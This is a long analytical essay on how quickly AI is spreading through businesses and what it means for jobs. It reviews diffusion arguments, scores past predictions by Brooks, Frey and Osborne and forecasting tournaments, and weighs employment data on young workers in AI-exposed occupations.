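Most businesses use AI much less than OpenAI does. In December 2026 Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey of American employees from the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, and that this share had not grown.

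These figures show that having access to AI is very different from depending on it. They are weaker evidence about agents, because they also count people who ask a chatbot to improve an email. Gallup's survey also predates Fable 5.2. The gap between industries fits both explanations. Computing firms work mostly with digital files, which general-purpose agents can handle with little fitting, but they also employ engineers who can do any fitting needed.

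AI companies have responded to slow adoption by hiring "forward-deployed engineers", who work directly with customers. They connect a model to the customer's records, set its permissions, write tests for the customer's work and adjust the system when it fails. The job is similar to a systems integrator's. This hiring is evidence that large firms cannot yet treat an agent like a new remote employee, who needs only an account and a manager.

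The growth of these teams is weaker evidence about whether integration costs are rising or falling. A company with ten times as many customers might employ five times as many engineers, so each customer would need half as much help. The engineers may also turn what they learn from one customer into a product for the next.

Some small firms manage without such help. Newport interviewed several owners who use AI heavily and found that they mostly had it write quick, rough programs to simplify parts of their operations. These programs didn't make large numbers of jobs unnecessary. But the firms were using a general-purpose system to build narrow ones, which suggests that AI can do some of the integration work that has kept automation expensive.

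### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, even if the technology advances rapidly. They distinguish four stages: the invention of better methods, the development of useful products, the decision to adopt those products, and diffusion as organizations adapt. Better models speed up the first stage, but the later stages depend mainly on people and institutions.

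Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for slow adoption. Where mistakes can be dangerous, users and regulators want evidence that AI is reliable before it is allowed to make decisions. Organizations need time to retrain staff, rewrite rules and find out which arrangements work. Developers also learn what a product needs by watching people use it, so slow adoption delays the improvements that would encourage more adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into directing and supervising AI systems.

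One objection is that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, according to research cited in Chicago Booth Review. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons ignore how intensively people use AI, and Gallup's figures support them. People could also adopt AI quickly because they already had the computers and phones they needed.

Another objection is that capable AI could remove some of the delays. An agent can read old documentation, write the software that links two systems and prepare test cases. It could not decide for the legal department whether to accept a risk, but it might shorten the months of engineering that often come before that decision. New firms could also build their operations around agents from the start and take customers from older competitors, so the economy could change faster than most existing firms do.

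Epoch's experience suggests that diffusion depends on capability more than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adoption followed quickly once the model was good enough, but this was a low-risk task at a small organization with expert staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for hospitals and banks, where a better model would still need the same approvals.

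### The weak-link argument

Another argument holds that people's remaining tasks become more valuable as machines take over the others. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings failed, although thousands of other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) used this as the model for *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product. In a simple version, the chance that a product succeeds is:

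Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the chance that one of the n tasks goes right. If people do each of a project's ten tasks correctly 90 percent of the time, the project succeeds 35 percent of the time. If AI takes over nine of the tasks and does each correctly 99 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 82 percent. Training the person to do the last task correctly 95 percent of the time would have added 2 percentage points before automation, but now it adds almost 5, so the firm has more reason to pay for a skilled person.

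The formula also shows why firms hesitate. If AI does each of its nine tasks correctly only 80 percent of the time, the project succeeds 12 percent of the time, much less often than with people alone. A modest loss of reliability on each task can make automation worthless, as practitioners often warn.

Whether a remaining human task protects workers depends on the task. If many people can do it, as with approving routine payments, competition may keep wages low however valuable the task is. Firms may also separate the task from the job and give it to one specialist who serves several teams. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), quoted in Chicago Booth Review, that the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together". That is a good reason to expect such jobs to survive partial automation, but a firm may still need fewer people to do them.

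The protection may also be temporary. A weak-link task is valuable only while machines cannot do it, and each new model may be able to do another one. Once AI can do the last remaining task, the person's work, which had been growing more valuable, suddenly loses its value. Good wages during partial automation would therefore be poor evidence that a job is safe.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. We would expect this if the weak-link argument is right, but a simpler explanation is that clients with big projects are more likely to ask for AI.

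### Two results of automating 90 percent of a job

As with Amodei's hopeful argument about jobs that are 90 percent automated, the effect on employment depends on demand. Two hypothetical industries, website design and payroll services, each employ 100 people who work 2,000 hours a year apiece. Every order takes 10 hours and costs the customer $500, all of it for labor at $50 an hour. AI then takes over tasks that used to fill nine of the ten hours. A person spends one hour on the remaining tasks and another checking the AI's work. Those two hours cost $100 and the AI costs $20, so an order now costs $120.

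How much sales grow depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers respond to price:

New sales = old sales × (old price / new price)^e

Suppose e is 1.5 for websites, because many small businesses would buy one if it were cheaper, and 0.5 for payroll, because a firm needs to pay its staff only a limited number of times a year.

| | Before, each industry | Websites after | Payroll after |
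|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per order | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Price per order | $500 | $120 | $120 |
| Orders per year | 20,000 | 170,000 | 41,000 |
| Workers | 100 | 170 | 41 |

The same technology raises employment by 70 percent in one industry and cuts it by 59 percent in the other. With these costs, employment grows only if e is above about 1.13. The falling price of AI has little effect on the result because labor makes up $100 of the $120.

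The difference between website design and payroll would widen if the AI became so reliable that nobody had to check it. An order would then take one human hour and cost $70, and website design would employ 191 people and payroll 27. So a forecaster who expects checking to disappear cannot conclude from that alone that more people will lose their jobs.

The website case optimistically assumes that customers keep responding as strongly to price cuts after the price has fallen by three-quarters, although most businesses want only one website. It also doesn't account for timing. An employer can cut staff within months of installing an agent, while new customers may take years to appear, so employment could fall at first even in an industry that eventually grows.

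## How past predictions of both sides turned out

Some predictions from each side are now old enough to check. Those from practitioners are mainly Brooks's, which have dates attached. The forecasters' predictions include a 2013 study's estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk from computers, and forecasts of AI progress that experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament.

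### How to score a prediction

To be scored, a prediction needs a date and a criterion that outsiders can check. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks wrote that the dexterity of robots in use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. That prediction has a date, but two people could watch the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether its dexterity is pathetic. His 2018 prediction that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027 is much easier to score, because anyone can look up the sales figures.

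For predictions stated as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Forecasters average the score over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would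 have scored, but one question is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries.

Brooks mostly gives "no earlier than" dates instead of probabilities. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date. If it happens 50 years later, or never, the prediction still counts as correct. A pessimist who answered "no earlier than 2100" to every question could keep a perfect record for decades without telling anyone anything useful. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars also includes a latest date, which means it can be wrong if the event comes late.

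### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks published his predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on January 1, 2018, and has promised to review them every year until 2050. The table shows some of them. Most of the outcomes come from two of his reviews, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from August.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome so far |
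|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo is in 14 cities |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of stops in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo has something close in San Francisco |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
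| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A major city closes a sizable area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | Almost no city has considered it |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |

In August, Brooks settled seven predictions early, which left none open with a date before 2030. He concludes that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. For example, his electric-car prediction is almost certain to count as correct, although 2027 now looks much too early.

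Brooks sometimes treats his earliest dates as estimates of when something will arrive, although a delay cannot, strictly speaking, make an earliest date wrong. In August he wrote that his dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one, were in danger because nobody had demonstrated such a robot. Figure published its results from 30 unfamiliar homes a month later, but it scored chores, not the ability to climb steps or squeeze past furniture.

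Brooks's prediction that AI's next big thing "beyond deep learning" would arrive was riskier because it gave a latest date as well as an earliest one. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. He is also generous in counting them as a success, since language models are deep neural networks. Someone who took "beyond deep learning" literally would say that the next big thing hasn't arrived yet.

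Rodney Brooks almost made a wrong prediction about when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. He did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38 percent a year. That growth is a counterexample to his view that complex hardware spreads slowly.

### Driverless taxis with remote staff

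Brooks's most important possible miss is his prediction about driverless taxis that let riders choose where to stop. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he doesn't count it as driverless, because people help the cars, and he finds the cars less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

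Brooks describes three groups of helpers: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who advise on stuck cars, and gig workers who go out to do things like shut a door a passenger left open. The cars' dependence on remote staff became obvious during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They sent so many requests at once that answers came late, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

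According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff only answer requests from the car, which can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only one team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle. But Senator Markey's office, which investigated seven operators, cites a federal investigation that casts doubt on the claim that the cars would ignore dangerous advice.

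For a forecast of job loss, the amount of human work per ride matters more than whether the car counts as driverless. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The figure leaves out cleaners, gig workers and customer agents, but a taxi driver has to be present for the whole ride and the wait before it. Most of the driver's work has disappeared, even if Brooks is right that the car isn't fully autonomous.

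Brooks thinks that whether such services make money depends mainly on how often humans have to intervene. In January he reported a common belief that Waymo's cars needed help every few miles. California data for July to September 2026 suggest a much lower rate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance, or about one every 200 miles, though this may leave out requests that staff answered while the car was moving. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew as fast as the driving did.

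Waymo's robotaxi service grew from five cities at the end of 2025 to 14 in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, the company opened the service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026). Later that month, it announced almost 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

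Demand has grown less smoothly. Hubbard reports that Waymo gave a record 1.5 million rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier, but weekly rides were only 8 percent above April's. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months after safety incidents. Its cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

Brooks now counts services that use remote help when judging his 50-city prediction, which makes it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong. Waymo would still have to add about 36 cities by the end of 2027 to do so.

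### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

The best-known forecast of job loss comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. They reached this number in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each one automatable or not.
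2. They described all 702 occupations in their data by nine features from a Labor Department database, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation.
3. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the features, and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation.
4. They added up the jobs in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking its predictions on the other half. Given one occupation that they had called automatable and one that they had not, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the model had learned the researchers' opinions, but not that those opinions were right. Its predictions also conflicted with some of their labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*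 points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet the model gave them a 94 percent chance of automation.

Frey and Osborne wrote that 47 percent of jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they made no attempt to estimate how many would be automated. They left out wages, regulation and partial automation, so their figure covers only technical capability, not its effect on employment. Many people still read it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne encouraged that reading by writing that most transportation workers and the bulk of office support staff were likely to be replaced in a first wave.

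Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast of what would be technically possible to automate looked up to two decades ahead, so its deadline of 2033 has not passed. Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge. They expected robots to keep struggling with irregular objects and cluttered spaces for a decade or two, which has mostly been true so far. They also considered creative and scientific work among the safest. They thought mathematicians were safe, for example, because machines would lack the necessary creativity. Mathematicians still have jobs, but that reasoning looks much less convincing now that AI has reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI has published new mathematical results from one of its models.

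### Occupations that were supposed to shrink

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics later reviewed 27 occupations that prominent writing on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. The table compares the Bureau's growth projections for some of them with what happened.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
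| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Cashiers | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Together, the supposedly threatened occupations grew slightly faster than total employment. Some shrank a lot, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in programmers mostly to offshoring, and the decline in telemarketers mostly to caller ID and "do not call" lists. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the collapse of telemarketing but been wrong about its cause.

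The Bureau's own forecasts for the 27 occupations were less accurate than the total suggests, because large errors in opposite directions canceled out. The Bureau had expected these occupations to grow more slowly than other jobs.

The review is good evidence against warnings that mass displacement was already under way in the 2010s. It does not directly test Frey and Osborne, because it uses examples from several works and treats their 47 percent figure as a predicted fall in the number of jobs. Its employment data also end before language models came into wide use.

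### Where forecasters expected too little of AI

Predictions about AI's abilities have often erred in the other direction. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other fields. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to results that AI later achieved. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

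| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result would have been hard to predict from earlier results in the contest. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), no AI system could earn a single point in 2023. One reached silver level in 2024, a point short of gold, and several claimed gold scores in 2025.

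Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. They predicted 12.7 percent, and many thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was at the far upper end of their predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023 was about right, with the best MATH score, 69.6 percent, slightly below his median.

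Some AI forecasts have been too high. When forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus overestimated progress, they often missed by a wide margin, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament*. The true value was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th percentiles.

### Are practitioners better at predicting deployment?

Practitioners may be better at predicting deployment, and forecasters at predicting capability. There is some evidence for the claim about deployment. In 2017, Brooks listed 20 predictions that company executives had made about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. Hinton's forecast about radiologists also failed, while Amodei's forecast about office jobs runs until 2030.

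The guess about capability has less support, because the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI on all four questions. Practitioners might have done even worse, but no comparable group answered the same questions. Knowledge of machine learning seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill.

Whether a prediction is too high or too low may depend more on its subject than on who makes it. The forecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Like factory automation, these technologies need plants, equipment and investment. People on both sides may therefore tend to underestimate progress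 in software and overestimate how quickly physical equipment spreads.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy, but still did not beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which favored these simple rules. A reader could still use them as a starting point, with separate trends for what AI can do and for how many workplaces use it.

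This evidence comes from very few cases. Brooks is one practitioner, he grades his own predictions, and he chose many of them in response to claims he already thought were exaggerated. He also picked the executives' predictions. Several of his successes depend on the same company, Waymo, so they are not independent. Practitioners whose confident predictions were wrong may have stopped mentioning them.

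The tournament has a clearer record, but only 38 of its 172 questions have answers so far, and its four AI results may all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Participants' accuracy on those 38 questions was unrelated to their views about long-term risks, so it does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The next questions come due in 2030, including one on labor force participation in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

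## What employment data show so far

The most disputed forecasts of job loss have deadlines in 2030 or later, but economists already have almost four years of employment data since the release of ChatGPT. The data show no mass displacement in the United States, but employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this fall AI has caused.

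### How economists look for an effect

Nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI. Economists therefore usually compare occupations with high and low exposure before and after the technology spread, a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is employment in the exposed occupations, B is employment in the others, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Suppose both start at 100. If A falls to 96 and B rises to 103, the estimated effect is −4 − 3, or −7 points. Subtracting the change in B removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as population growth.

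The subtraction does not remove other shocks that hit exposed occupations harder than others. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Brookings cites a study that found job postings for exposed occupations were already declining in 2022, before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations also tend to suit remote work, and remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners.

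Poor measures of exposure to AI tend to hide its effect on employment. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on what AI could do but low on current use. Suppose AI has cut employment by 10 percent in exposed occupations and not at all elsewhere, but a researcher misclassifies a fifth of each group. The group labeled "exposed" then shows a fall of 8 percent and the other a fall of 2 percent, so the researcher estimates an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

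Small samples hide effects too. If a survey reaches n people in a group before and n after, the smallest rise in unemployment that it would detect four times out of five is roughly:

m = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the group's unemployment rate at the start. If p is 6 percent and there are 1,000 people in each period, m is about 3 percentage points, so the survey would usually miss a rise from 6 to 8 percent. With 100,000 people, m is about 0.3 points.

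By contrast, the method exaggerates the loss when young people take unexposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and 10 who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones. Employment falls by 10 percent in the exposed group and rises by 10 percent in the unexposed group. The measured gap is 20 percentage points, although everyone still has a job.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

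The most influential American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure and follows employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

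The 19 percent gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers, so it does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Young workers have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. German manufacturers with robots similarly created fewer jobs for people entering the labor market. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. If it had grown by 6 percent like the rest of the sample, it would be about 8 percent higher. Some of the 19 percent therefore probably reflects young people who took a different job, not people without one.

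Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap, but they call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused it. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that of the same age group in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. One column uses firms with continuous records since 2018, and the other uses firms with continuous records since 2021.

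| Adjustment | Since 2018 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, though the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and may fit office work poorly. But adjusting for education shrinks the gap by half or more, and in the second column the gap is no longer statistically significant. If graduates have fared badly for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect. However, AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect.

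Part of the gap may also be a return to normal after the pandemic. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the other 17.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in that survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 13.2 points in the ADP data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain a little of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than average, so the payroll data may miss young people who found work at small firms.

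The survey and the payroll data show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, of 21 and 23 points respectively. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. There is therefore good evidence of a large gap in the white-collar industries where AI is most likely to matter, but the national gap is probably well below 19 percent.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

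If AI were causing the decline, one might expect it to be concentrated at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not.

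The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment declined in exposed occupations, as it did in the United States, but firms that adopted AI did not account for the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired, kept and dismissed young workers at about the same rates as other workplaces.

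Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing procedures. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs. The new tasks give some support to the friction explanation, since firms needed people to integrate and supervise even an ordinary chatbot.

The Danish study is strong evidence against the idea that firms stop hiring graduates once they buy chatbots, but weaker evidence about the whole labor market. Firms that adopt AI may take customers from firms that don't, as firms with robots did, and comparing the two groups would not show how many jobs the industry lost. Some firms may also hire less because they expect AI to improve, even if they barely use it yet. The study's records also end before AI agents that can complete long tasks became available.

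### Why national figures look calm

An October 14, 2026, analysis of the whole American labor market by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked the arrival of AI.

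If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the most at-risk occupations should fall, according to a 2025 Brookings analysis. But Brookings found that the mix of occupations had changed at about the same pace as it did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Tracking this mix works well for detecting large shifts, but it can easily miss losses in small groups. If a group with 5 percent of the nation's jobs loses a fifth of them, the loss is only 1 percent of all jobs.

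Anthropic's economists also "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", McCrory wrote in July 2026. Lichtenberg reports that there were then about as many job openings as unemployed people, and that employment among people in their prime working years was near its highest level in decades. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned of mass job loss, so its economists had no obvious reason to understate the problem, although the company benefits if the public fears its products less.

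Other unemployment data are consistent with McCrory's findings. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

But such comparisons can miss the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is not counted under any occupation. Entry-level hiring of programmers could therefore collapse without raising the measured unemployment rate for programmers.

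### Mixed evidence on graduates

Studies of recent graduates avoid this problem because they can include people who have never worked. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government survey to examine recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, months when many graduates look for work. They found no significant rise relative to earlier summers, to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

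*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares fields of study and finds more reason for concern. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Both findings can be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed majors, a 5-point fall in their employment lowers the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which a small survey could easily miss.

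The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause, since unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. But people without degrees also hold jobs exposed to AI, which weakens this argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which include many clerical and support jobs.

The evidence on wages is also mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, estimate in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The declines were largest among low-paid service workers, whom one would not expect AI to affect first, which is a reason to suspect another cause.

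### How strong the case against AI is

The best evidence that AI is reducing entry-level hiring is a combination of four patterns. The gap for young workers kept growing after interest rates peaked. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to complete tasks for them rather than to improve their own work. It shrinks steadily with age, and it is widest in the states where people use Claude most. Interest rates, remote work or a pandemic backlog might each explain one of these patterns, but none easily explains all four.

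The evidence for a cause other than AI comes from better comparisons but less recent data. Danish firms that adopted AI did not cut back on young workers more than other firms did, and adjusting for education removes at least half of the American gap. An economist who trusts the Danish study's design could reasonably conclude that something else has hurt beginners in office work, and that they happen to work in jobs exposed to AI.

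AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some white-collar occupations, but by less than the headline figure. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (Goldman Sachs, April 2026) also estimated a small effect, with a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by December the investment bank's analysts considered the impact "increasingly visible" in a few industries. Companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, but only about 1,200 in October. These counts can be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts that follow over-hiring, or too low, because they leave out everyone a firm decided not to hire.

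### Goldman's estimate of one worker in eleven

In October 2026 the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about one in eleven, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent. 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese news report, explains the calculation. In the past, each 1 percent gain in productivity from new technology raised the share of workers leaving their jobs by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2. Goldman expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15 percent:

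Displaced: 15 × 0.6 = 9 percent

Slower hiring: 15 × 0.2 = 3 percent

The result depends directly on the 15 percent productivity gain. If AI raised productivity by only 5 percent, the same method would give 3 percent displaced. The method also assumes that AI will affect jobs as earlier technologies did, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The 9 percent includes people who leave their current jobs and find new ones, so the shock would be smaller than the figure may suggest. The Miami Herald puts Briggs's figure at 15 million workers and reports that he expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year if the losses take ten years. The American economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating 5 percent more would absorb the 1.5 million workers who would be displaced each year over that decade.

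Some occupations could fare much worse. Goldman studied 25 that technology had disrupted in the past, including proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers, and found that employment in them fell by an average of 25 percent in five years. Employment of photo processors fell by almost 60 percent. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had hit them hard, so they illustrate severe disruption rather than the typical case. Most of the decline came from more people leaving these jobs, with reduced hiring contributing less. Among young workers in AI-exposed jobs, reduced hiring has so far contributed more than departures, which could mean that AI's effects are still at an early stage or that AI isn't the main cause.

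### Why layoffs may wait for a recession

Briggs also found that firms tend to automate and cut staff when the economy slows. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. In the 25 disrupted occupations, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

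A firm might delay layoffs after adopting AI. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks, and AI now lets 80 of them do the same work. While business is growing, the insurer can give the other 20 something else to do and avoid severance pay and damage to morale. If a recession then cuts its business by 10 percent, it needs only 72 clerks instead of the 90 it would need without AI. It lays off 28 people at once, 18 of them because of software it may have bought years earlier.

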